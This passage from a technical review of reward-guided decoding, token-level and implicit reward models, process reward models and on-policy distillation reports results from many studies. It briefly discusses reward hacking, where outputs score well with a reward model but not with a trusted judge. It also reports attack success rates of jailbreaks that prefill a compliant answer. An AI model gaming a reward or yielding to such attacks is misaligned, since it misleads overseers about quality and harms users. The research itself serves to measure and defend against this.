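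The best threshold was about 1.0 across models and tasks. In the treaty example, the probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 give an entropy of 0.71 in natural logarithms, the usual convention. This is below the threshold, so SIA would leave the year to the reference model, which gets it wrong three times in ten. A 50–50 split between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.69, so the threshold selects places where several continuations are plausible and can miss a choice between one right word and one wrong one. The researchers acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects on the rest of the answer.

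Entropy was still the best method tested for choosing which positions to steer. Choosing positions at random did much worse. Steering only the opening tokens worked fairly well for safety but poorly for helpfulness, and rules based on the model's attention gave inconsistent results.

For nearly every model, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results. Harmful requests needed more steering than ordinary ones because the model was more uncertain when answering them, especially near the start. The table compares SIA with steering every token on 100 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval and 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a safety test. Each cell gives the average score from a separate reward model, followed by GPT-4o's rating out of 10.

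| Model | Requests | Unguided | Every token | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary | 2.55 / 6.66 | 4.16 / 6.89 | 6.20 / 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 2.39 / 7.17 | 9.70 / 7.18 | 11.07 / 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | −12.50 / 3.99 | 1.54 / 6.09 | 1.37 / 6.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful | −10.27 / 3.27 | 12.86 / 8.11 | 12.66 / 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmful | 3.67 / 6.63 | 15.95 / 9.56 | 15.45 / 9.34 |
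| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful | −23.34 / 1.53 | 1.34 / 5.49 | 0.95 / 5.33 |

SIA's clearest advantage is on ordinary requests with the Qwen models. Elsewhere the two methods perform similarly, so SIA's main benefit is that it needs fewer reward-model runs. With Qwen3-4B, steering every token raised the separate reward model's score on ordinary requests by more than 7 points but left GPT-4o's rating almost unchanged. That reward model belongs to the same family as the one that supplied the training scores, so both may give high scores to features of the text that GPT-4o does not rate as highly.

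Steering fewer tokens also allows stronger guidance. When Hu and colleagues steered every token, raising the strength made both Qwen models markedly worse on ordinary requests. When they steered fewer tokens, higher strengths gave better results than they could get by steering every token. *A Coin Flip Per Token* reports a similar trade-off for activation steering, where the best strength tended to rise as the share of steered positions fell.

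Lin and Zhang intervene even less often, only at positions where the model is uncertain. Their method inserts a token chosen with the reward model's gradient, then keeps the best of several continuations. They tested it on harmful requests for which an attacker had already written the start of a compliant answer. With an entropy threshold of 1.5, inserted tokens made up 9.7% of the text and 26% of attacks succeeded. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 increased the inserted share to 16.2% but reduced the attack success rate only to 25%. Raising it to 2.0 reduced the inserted share to 6.3%, and 38% of attacks succeeded.

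### Setting the strength by rule

Most developers choose the guidance strength by trying several values. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* instead sets a target for the average reward and uses the smallest strength that reaches it for each prompt. Of all the ways to meet the target, this one stays closest to the original model in KL divergence.

In the treaty example, the right year earns 1.2 and a wrong one 0.2. A target average reward of 1.1 requires the right year 90% of the time, which a strength of about 1.3 achieves. If the reference model already gave the right year 95% of the time, the rule would set the strength to zero. The method has been shown to work for images, but the average reward at each strength would be harder to estimate for text. Because the target is based on the measured reward, the rule limits unnecessary steering but can't detect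 reward hacking.

Detecting hacking requires some measurements of true quality. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of answers that have both a reward-model score and a trusted score, perhaps from a larger model too expensive for everyday use. It then finds the setting at which further selection stops improving the trusted score. In the best-of-n example above, that point is about 2.6 samples, which rounds to 3. In one of their simulations, the reward model's scores were wrong only for the top 5% of answers. Once n reached about 50, tuning a softer version of best-of-n improved true quality by about 10% over the ordinary version.

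A developer may also need to balance a reward against a safety cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, replace the reward with

reward − λ · cost

where the cost measures harmfulness. Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while another has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0. With λ at 0, the first answer scores higher. With λ at 0.6, the scores are 1.8 and 2, so the safer answer wins.

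The developer sets a limit on the average cost, and the method, called LARA, finds the smallest λ that meets it. Raising λ never increases the average cost under the optimal model, so a simple search can raise λ when the cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. The researchers used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. To guard against unfamiliar prompts, they repeated the calculation on resampled data and chose a value near the top of the resulting range.

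For Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20 sampling, the results were:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | limit out of reach |

Near the limit of what the model can do, a small gain in safety, measured as a lower cost, requires a very large increase in λ, and helpfulness then counts for little. The main experiments used a λ of 0.6. Raising it to 2.0 made the answers noticeably less helpful and only slightly safer.

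LARA sets the weight of the safety cost, λ, and leaves the overall guidance strength to the developer. For token-by-token steering, Chittepu and colleagues fixed the strength at 2, so a λ of 0.6 gave the cost an effective strength of 1.2. The theory behind λ covers whole answers, and they describe its use in token-level decoders as a heuristic.

The token-level methods ARGS, PARGS and Controlled Decoding gave weak results. Their answers were safer than the unguided model's but less helpful, according to reward models not used for steering. A guidance strength of 2 may already have been too high, but the experiment didn't vary it. GPT-4o-mini rated Controlled Decoding much more favourably. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models. GPT-4o-mini was apparently judging overall quality, so its ratings are a poor guide to a setting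 that trades helpfulness against harmlessness.

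## Whether token-based rewards judge unfamiliar text correctly

Training and steering both need a reward that gives sensible scores to whatever the language model writes, and much of that text differs from the answers in the reward's training data. It can differ in wording or in domain. In a wording shift, the answer means the same but uses other tokens, such as "The fighting stopped in 1848" instead of "The war ended in 1848". In a domain shift, the subject or task changes, for example from everyday chat to code.

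How accurately a reward scores text under each shift depends partly on how it computes the score. Researchers call an ordinary reward model, with its added output layer, an explicit reward model. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes an implicit reward as the scaled sum of per-token differences in log-probability between the trained model and the reference model. Both kinds can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

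### The same answer in other words

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two kinds on very simple answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agree, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagree, which they labelled as rejected. They trained on 80 prompts, kept 40 for testing, and wrote new versions of the answers for the test. Some examples are:

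| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Training wording | "A truthful reply is yes" | "Considering the statement, I say no" |
| Training wording | "In my view, the answer is sure" | "My judgement: never" |
| New wording | "My response would be certainly" | "I lean toward nope" |

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50%. The results are averages over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters:

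| Answers | Prompts | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| New wording | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| New wording | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit reward made no errors on new prompts, but with new wording it gave the disagreeing answer the higher score almost every time, which is far worse than guessing. Results were similar with other learning rates and values of β.

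The choice of sentences may have made the failure more extreme. Both new agreeing answers begin with "My", and in training only rejected answers began with that word. The test also used two new wordings on each side, so the 2% figure is not an estimate of how often implicit rewards fail on paraphrases in general.

### Why the particular tokens matter

To explain the result, Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step changes the reward of an answer outside the training pair. They simplified the problem by holding the model's internal states fixed and letting training change only the last layer. If h is the state for a prompt and answer, the change in an explicit reward is proportional to

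h(new answer) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

Language models tend to have similar internal states for texts with similar meanings. When a preferred answer gains reward, a new answer with the same meaning therefore gains reward too, even if the two share no tokens.

An implicit reward behaves differently. Suppose the possible answers to a prompt are "yes", "certainly", "no" and "nope", each a single token, and the training pair prefers "yes" to "no". Suppose also that the states are pairs of numbers, in which the first mostly records agreement: (1, 0.2) for "yes", (0.9, −0.3) for "certainly", (−1, 0.1) for "no" and (−0.8, 0.3) for "nope". The changes, in units of a small training step, are:

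| Answer | In the training pair? | Starting probability | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | Preferred | 0.4 | +2.02 | +0.8 |
| no | Rejected | 0.2 | −1.99 | −1.2 |
| certainly | No | 0.3 | +1.77 | −0.2 |
| nope | No | 0.1 | −1.57 | −0.2 |

For the implicit reward, the step raises the softmax score of "yes" by 1, lowers that of "no" by 1 and leaves those of "certainly" and "nope" unchanged. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the log-probability of every token also falls by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. "Certainly" and "nope" therefore lose the same amount, so training never separates their rewards.

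With longer answers, the change is a sum over all pairs of one token from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two tokens' prefixes, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is positive when the tokens are the same but can be negative when they differ, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Raising the reward of a preferred answer can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrase, which is how accuracy can fall below 50%.

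Razin and colleagues also prove a theorem about tokens that never appeared in training. It assumes that:

- the internal states stay fixed
- every training answer is one token long
- both kinds of reward model are able to rank every training pair correctly
- training uses gradient descent with small enough steps, and the implicit reward's reference model is its own starting point.

Under these conditions, both models eventually fit the training data perfectly. The implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of one-token answers that were absent from training is exactly 50% throughout, regardless of the internal states. The explicit reward eventually ranks a new pair correctly if the max-margin separator does. This separator is the direction in the space of internal states that divides preferred from rejected training answers by the widest margin.

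The guarantee for explicit rewards depends on the quality of the internal states. In the agreement experiment, the states were good enough for the separator to rank all the reworded pairs correctly in models already trained to follow instructions, and about 97% of them in the others. The theorem does not explain the implicit reward's 2%, because the answers in the experiment had several tokens and training changed all the weights.

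### Ordinary answers and other subjects

Razin and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with realistic answers and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat. To test changes in wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French and Spanish. They read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning. To test changes in domain, they used existing test sets of mathematics and code.

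| Test answers | Shift | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | None | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat, paraphrased | Wording | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat, in French | Wording | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat, in Spanish | Wording | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | Domain | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Domain | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | Domain | 75.4% | 83.0% |

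The explicit reward was more accurate on every version of the chat answers, and the implicit reward did as well or better on mathematics and code. Paraphrasing the chat answers lowered the accuracy of the two rewards by similar amounts, 6.5 and 6.7 points, so most of the gap between them was present on the original answers. Razin and colleagues attribute that gap to wording as well, since new answers to similar prompts resemble the training answers more in meaning than in tokens. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, and translation into French narrowed the gap instead of widening it.

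Training on mathematics gave clearer evidence. After training on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, both rewards were about 97% accurate on new pairs from the same source. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit reward was 98.8% accurate and the implicit one 51.5%. The researchers count this as a wording shift because the subject is the same, although the problems come from a different collection. Neither reward generalised to chat, where accuracy was between 43% and 49%. On code, the implicit reward again did better, scoring 74.0% against 60.4%. The researchers leave explaining that advantage to future work.

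They also tested a third design, in which the language model reads an answer, is asked whether it is correct, and scores it by the probability it assigns to "Yes". This design averaged 66.6% on the reworded and translated chat answers, about the same as the explicit reward. After training on mathematics, it scored 91.8% on the RewardBench pairs. The weakness therefore seems to come from adding up the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, rather than from using a language model's probabilities in itself.

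Explicit rewards can also become less accurate when wording changes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which a reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar data. Its accuracy fell to 65.7% when random words replaced some of the words in the answers, and to 70.3% when the prompts were in another language.

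### Whether generating gets in the way of judging

A rival explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards is that the same model both scores and writes answers, so raising an answer's implicit reward means raising its probability. If correct answers are much harder to produce than to check, training an implicit reward would seem harder than training an explicit one, because the model must learn to produce correct answers rather than only check them.

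Razin and colleagues prove that this argument fails. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ and β both at 0.1, the factor is 2.7. A model that answers correctly once in a million attempts could therefore learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones perfectly and still answer correctly fewer than three times in a million.

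The researchers tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point in a network exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a valid one is generally hard. They trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 networks of ten points, using a model with 1 billion parameters. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. But the implicit reward's own language model wrote no valid routes for any network, including those in its training data.

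### An earlier comparison with different results

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already observed that implicit rewards lose more accuracy on unfamiliar data than explicit rewards do. They trained both on three preference datasets, using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and tested each reward on data from other sources. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, including two narrower tests, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. The explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments on unfamiliar data, compared with 52% on familiar data.

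The two narrower tests separated changes in the prompts from changes in the answers. In one, the researchers trained the rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source, but a different language model wrote the answers. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests.

Lin and colleagues found almost no gap on familiar data, and they found that the implicit reward did worse when the prompts changed. Both findings conflict with those of Razin and colleagues. The second conflict may come from the choice of test. News and Reddit summaries are both English summaries, so they are much more alike than code and chat. Neither study shows which new subjects suit an implicit reward.

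The weaker reward also led to a weaker language model. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, then ran two more rounds in which a reward model ranked the model's new answers to create more training pairs. After the first DPO training, a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's 10.1% of the time, corrected for length. That rate rose to 13.9% when an explicit reward ranked the answers, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

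### From whole answers to single tokens

All these tests rank whole answers, and none checks the score of an individual token. An implicit reward is the sum of its token rewards, so if it puts two answers in the wrong order, some of the token rewards must be wrong. A correct order is much weaker evidence that the token rewards are right, because training on finished answers can produce the right totals while giving credit to the wrong tokens. The implicit reward's good results on code are therefore not evidence that it would find the faulty token in a program.

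The theorem about unseen tokens more closely matches steering, where the decoder compares candidate tokens after the same prefix. If neither of two candidates had appeared in training and the theorem's assumptions held, both would get the same reward, and the choice between them would depend only on the reference model. But nearly every common token appears somewhere in a large preference dataset, so a more likely problem is a token that the training data happened to associate with bad answers, as may have happened with "My" in the agreement experiment.

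Autoregressive reward models, such as the one in GenARM, also add up log-probabilities token by token, but without a reference model. Razin and colleagues tested this kind of score by removing the reference model from an implicit reward based on Llama 3.1 8B. Again, it was less accurate than the explicit reward when the wording changed, and had similar or higher accuracy when the domain changed. This is expected, because a frozen reference model contributes nothing to the gradient, so removing it still leaves a reward that depends on the particular tokens. The experiment did not include GenARM, or PARM and UniARM, which build on it, so how much accuracy those systems lose on reworded text is still unknown.

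A second variation is more encouraging for token-level control. The researchers gave an explicit reward model the average of the internal states at all the answer's tokens, instead of only the last state, and it performed about as well on new wording as before. Token rewards computed by an output layer, as in TLCR or TCRM, might therefore avoid the weakness of summed log-probabilities. To test this, researchers would need to check their scores token by token on paraphrased answers.

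### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

One argument for scoring larger pieces of text is that a single token often has little meaning by itself. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit reward models that score tokens, sentences or whole answers. All three started from Llama 3.1 8B and learned from the same chat comparisons.

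In the sentence-level model, a sentence's reward is the change in score from the end of the previous sentence to the end of this one. The score for the answer is a weighted sum of these changes:

score = Σ weight(sentence) × (score after sentence − score before sentence)

The model learns the weights along with the scores. If all the weights were equal, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave an ordinary whole-answer reward model. Unequal weights prevent this cancellation, so comparisons of finished answers also train the intermediate scores.

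On RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, the sentence-level model was 2.7% more accurate on average than the whole-answer model, and it had the highest average of the three. The researchers then used the rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model. A judge compared answers from the model trained with sentence rewards with those from each alternative:

| Alternative | Sentence rewards preferred | After correcting for length |
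|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer reward | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token-level reward | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Sentence-level model, used only for a total score | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Whole-answer model, applied at sentence ends | 76.5% | 59.5% |

After controlling for length, the advantage over the whole-answer reward nearly disappears, and 51.4% on 805 prompts could easily be due to chance. The lead over token-level rewards is clearer. The last row is consistent with other evidence that a reward model trained only on finished answers scores unfinished ones poorly.

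The study doesn't include a controlled shift in wording or domain. RewardBench differs from the training data in several ways at once, so the 2.7% gain can't be attributed to better generalisation. Scoring at the sentence level wasn't enough by itself to improve results, as a version that averaged the raw scores at sentence ends did worse than the whole-answer model.

### Process reward models outside mathematics

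Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, have been tested more directly on new subjects. Most were trained only on mathematics. According to Liu and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues found that one such model generalised to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history.

In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a broader test from 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. The 13 process reward models tested, nearly all of them trained on mathematics, detected errors far less well than on ProcessBench, which uses mathematics solutions. The process reward models tended to miss errors, while general-purpose language models more often reported errors in correct steps.

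Solution length and the types of error may also contribute to the drop, along with unfamiliar subjects. Solutions in LSR-Ben average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, so there are more places to look for the first error. In the logic problems, 81% to 95% of the errors were invalid inferences, whereas in chemistry nearly half were miscalculations, which a model trained on mathematics has presumably seen often.

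Transfer into mathematics is also weak. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a process reward model on synthetic symbolic problems and tested it on ProcessBench. The model's F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, still far below the 44.9 scored by TCRM, which learned from the outcomes of mathematics problems.

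Models still make many mistakes when trained on the subjects they are tested on, so poor transfer doesn't explain all of the difficulty outside mathematics. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained and tested models on solutions from 14 fields, including law, health and engineering. The model trained on step labels had an F1 score of 49.5, and the one trained only on final outcomes had 46.0. Both wrongly reported an error in about two-thirds of the correct solutions.

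Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, asked whether scoring steps is still worthwhile in these fields. They used reward models to choose the best of several solutions. In mathematics, scoring each step worked better than scoring only the outcome, as earlier studies had found. Across 14 fields, the two approaches worked about equally well when the reward model output a number directly. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, scoring the outcome was clearly better, and this combination was the only method that improved results in every field. The researchers trained the models on data from all 14 fields, so the comparison shows how well step scoring works across subjects but is only indirect evidence of how well it transfers to new ones.

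They suggest two causes. The first is that a reward model's mistakes accumulate over a long solution. If it wrongly rejected 2% of correct steps, and a solution passed only if every step did, a correct 10-step solution would pass 82% of the time, but a correct 50-step solution would pass only 36%. Solutions in which an early mistake is later corrected also fare badly, because checking stops at the first error. The second cause is unreliable training labels. Expert marking of steps in law or medicine is expensive, so a language model supplied the labels, and simulations in mathematics showed that the direct step scorer was particularly sensitive to wrong ones.

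In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give another reason to expect poor transfer: a step in a proof is a different kind of unit from a step in a program. This is their judgement, not a measurement. *ContextPRM* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by training a reward model to check whether each step follows coherently from the previous ones, rather than whether it is correct. It reports consistent gains outside mathematics, though reasoning can be coherent and still start from a false premise.

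Errors in step scores also affect the token rewards that P2T derives from them. If a process reward model marks a sound legal argument as faulty, P2T divides the penalty among the argument's tokens. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that P2T may help less in fields where the process reward model is unreliable, but they did not measure the effect.

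## Whether the control carries over to unfamiliar tasks

Even a reward that judges unfamiliar text correctly can produce a model that does well only on tasks like those it was trained on. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model's probabilities score every token the student model writes.

### Harder problems

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch, so they controlled all of its training. This initial training used synthetic mathematics problems that take 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and this copy became the teacher. Another copy, the student, learned from the teacher on the same problems. The hardest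 test used problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had trained on.

The researchers measured how much of the teacher's improvement reached the student:

share gained = (student's accuracy − original accuracy) / (teacher's accuracy − original accuracy)

The student gained 93–96% of its teacher's improvement over the original model on problems of the trained difficulty, and 76–86% on problems harder than any in its training. For example, if the original model solved 20% of problems, the teacher 60% and the student 52%, the student would have gained 80% of the teacher's improvement.

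With a realistic model, distillation worsened performance on harder problems. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three copies of Qwen3-8B, one each on GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH and DAPO (both competition problems). They then distilled each of these teachers into a fresh Qwen3-8B, the student. On the tests they classed as in-distribution, GSM8K and MATH500, the students averaged 97% of their teachers' scores. On three harder competition tests, AMC23, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the students averaged 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B, which scored about 79%.

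| How Qwen3-8B was trained | Average change on the harder tests |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on one dataset | −11.4 points |
| Distillation from one of those models | −8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on two or three datasets | −15.7 |
| Distillation from two or three of the teachers | −11.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | −3.0 |

The teacher, Qwen3-32B, was generally better than the original 8-billion-parameter model, including on the harder tests. Its students reached 99% of its score on the in-distribution tests but lost 3.0 points on the others, so a capable teacher did not prevent this loss when the training questions were narrow.

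### Whether the token-level signal is to blame

These results don't show that token-level rewards cause forgetting, because the teachers, trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, forgot more. The students' average drop in performance was 75% of their teachers'. In the synthetic study, students gained 76–86% of their teacher's improvement on harder problems. Both results are consistent with students copying most of their teacher's behaviour outside the training range, whether that behaviour is better or worse.

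Wang and colleagues suggest that distillation forgets less because it changes the weights less. In their experiments, the change was 55% as large as with reinforcement learning. For a teacher that is the optimal model for some reward, with the student's starting point as the reference model, the log-ratio at a given prefix is

log(P_teacher / P_start) = η · A − constant

Here A is the advantage, scaled to a variance of 1, and η depends on how strongly the reward shaped the teacher. The constant has no effect on the average update. The first distillation step therefore points in the same direction as a reinforcement learning step but is η times as long. If damage to other skills grows with the square of the change in weights, a change 55% as large should do about 30% of the damage. The measured damage was 75% as large, so this explanation is incomplete at best. The formula describes only the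 first step, and the researchers treat the link between smaller changes and less forgetting as a hypothesis.

The choice of tests also affects the size of the loss. Wang and colleagues classed a test as in-distribution if all three teachers scored above 97% of the original model's score, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. A test could count as unfamiliar only if at least one teacher had got worse at it. The label therefore partly reflects the teachers' forgetting, and partly the students' too, because they copy those teachers. Thresholds of 95%, 96% and 98% gave the same grouping, but they have the same flaw. The label also fits the DAPO students poorly, since AIME problems are not a new kind of task for a model trained on competition problems.

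The synthetic study avoids this flaw because it defines difficulty as the number of operations. The result with Qwen3-32B is less affected because that model was not used in the labelling.

The main student models all had 8 billion parameters. In a more limited check with a 235-billion-parameter model, the researchers found no sign that the problem shrinks with size. They repeated some evaluations with different random samples but did not repeat the training runs. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few points on one test could be chance.

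### How the teacher affects what the student loses

Stronger evidence about the cause comes from experiments that keep the token-level method fixed and change the teacher. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained five Qwen models on mathematics, starting from versions without any instruction training. They ran each experiment twice and tested the models on mathematics and on seven other benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense and instruction following. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the changes in points were:

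| Training | Mathematics | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions | +16.0 | −2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | +14.1 | +0.8 |
| Distillation from the model trained by reinforcement learning | +14.2 | +0.8 |
| Distillation from the model trained on written solutions | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| Distillation from a 14-billion-parameter model | +0.2 | −1.1 |

All three distilled students received token-level rewards, but only two got worse on the other benchmarks. The 14-billion-parameter teacher had no extra training in mathematics, and its predictions differed from the student's on every subject. Xu and colleagues compared how much distillation changed the student's next-token probabilities on the other benchmarks and on mathematics. The two changes were about equal with the 14-billion-parameter teacher, but with the teacher trained by reinforcement learning,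 the change on the other benchmarks was only 7% as large as the change on mathematics.

Reinforcement learning caused no forgetting here, perhaps because the model had less ability to lose. It averaged 31% on the mathematics tests before training, whereas the Qwen3-8B that Wang and colleagues started from was already a strong reasoner. The studies also differ in which tasks they count as unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues count AMC23 and AIME as in-domain tests and look for forgetting outside mathematics.

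Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found much wider transfer. Training on short English mathematics problems made students better at Chinese problems, at chains of problems where later ones depend on earlier answers, and at code. Even training on GSM8K alone gave more than 80% of the usual gain on six mathematics tests, including AIME. Problems that the teacher never solved were as useful as those it always solved, so students learned how the teacher reasons rather than its answers to particular problems.

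The difference from Wang and colleagues' results probably comes from the teachers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the teachers were better than their students at hard mathematics. When teacher and student came from the same original model, the student moved close to the teacher's level even in subjects outside the training questions. This could also do harm. One student's science score fell below where it had started because its teacher was weak at science.

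Teachers that came from a different original model than the student helped mainly on the kind of problem used in training. For example, Light-R1-14B scored higher than Polaris-7B on the tests but produced a weaker student, because only Polaris-7B came from the same original model as the student. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B also come from different original models, which may be why the stronger teacher in Wang and colleagues' experiment did not pass on its skill at harder problems.

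Transfer between subjects makes it harder to combine specialist teachers. Developers often send mathematics questions to one teacher and coding questions to another, but each teacher also changes the student outside its own subject. Li and colleagues found that changing the mix of questions improved some skills but worsened others.

Training on the student's own answers also seems to help it keep old skills. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter student learned to behave like a larger teacher that had safety instructions in its prompt. The student's accuracy on a medical test stayed at its starting level, about 4 points above that of a version that did not train on its own answers. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports a similar benefit on harder variants of Countdown, an arithmetic task, but the benefit did not reliably persist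 after a later round of reinforcement learning.

Facts transfer from teacher to student less well than skills. In synthetic tests with four models, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) found that students gave exactly the right answer over 95% of the time when the teacher had learned a new skill, but never much more than 30% of the time when it had learned new facts, even on the training questions. The teacher assigned high probability to the right digits, while the student kept spreading its probability over candidates it couldn't distinguish.

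### Other languages

A student can also gain accuracy in a new language while losing control over which language it writes in. Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning*, distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher into Qwen3-1.7B, using questions either in English alone or in English, Korean and Japanese. They compared the plain reward with a "delta" reward, which replaces the student's log-probability with that of the teacher's base model and is meant to isolate what the teacher learned in its later training.

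The table shows results when the model answers without the long reasoning it can write first. Accuracy is the average over seven Korean benchmarks, and the last two columns give the share of answers in the language of the question.

| Reward | Training questions | Accuracy in Korean | Korean answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 37.4% | – | – |
| Plain | English | 50.1% | 83.6% | 40.5% |
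| Plain | Three languages | 48.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Delta | English | 59.3% | 48.3% | 29.6% |
| Delta | Three languages | 56.5% | 90.5% | 90.9% |

Training on English questions alone raised Korean accuracy as much as training on a mixture did, but the students often answered Korean and Japanese questions in English, which a test that checks only the final number would not detect.

When the model wrote out long reasoning first, English-only training with the plain reward lowered Korean accuracy from 63.7% to 48.5% and English accuracy by only 1 point. With the delta reward, Korean accuracy rose to 65.1%.

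### Skills taught separately

Some tasks need several skills at once. Wang and colleagues taught students pairs of skills, with a suitable teacher for each, and then tested tasks that required both. For coding and long documents, the scores were:

| Model | Coding | Long documents | Code in long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 92.7% | 40.5% | 44% |
| Student taught coding | 95.1% | 38.8% | 42% |
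| Student taught long documents | 90.9% | 56.2% | 40% |
| Student taught both | 96.3% | 53.7% | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning on both | 96.9% | 38.8% | 46% |
| Coding teacher | 97.6% | – | 50% |
| Long-document teacher | – | 62.0% | 58% |

The student taught both skills improved at each but did no better than the original model at combining them. Every score in the last column is even, which suggests a test of 50 questions, so a 2-point difference is probably a single question. The 14-point gap to the long-document teacher is harder to attribute to chance.

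The other pairs gave mixed results. After learning to code and use outside tools, a student fixed 8.1% of a set of real software problems, compared with 6.6% for the original model and 9.8% for the teacher. After learning mathematics and how to work with long documents, another student improved from 55.4% to 60.6% on one combined test but fell from 50.9% to 49.8% on another.

In the three settings, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks, in relative terms, but only 4% below on average on the separate skills. The teachers were larger, with about 30 billion parameters, which may account for part of the gap. Reinforcement learning on the same pairs of skills did slightly worse, averaging 26% below the best teacher, so again the problem isn't specific to token-level rewards.

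A small arithmetic experiment shows that a student distilled from two teachers can combine skills that neither teacher can combine. Wang and colleagues trained one teacher on an operation A, applied once or repeatedly, and another on an operation B. Each teacher solved only 1–2% of problems that required both operations. A student that learned from both teachers solved 78% of problems that required A then B and 74% of those that required B then A, averaged over five runs. Reinforcement learning on both operations raised these figures to 93% and 90%, possibly because it checks whether the answer is right, whereas distillation only measures agreement with imperfect teachers.

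### Broader data and replay

Narrow training questions seem to be part of the problem, so Wang and colleagues tried a broader mix. They kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher and replaced 10% of the GSM8K questions with problems from OpenR1, a more varied mathematics collection. The student then scored higher than the original Qwen3-8B on all five mathematics tests. It matched its teacher on AIME and beat it on AMC23, 100% to 95%.

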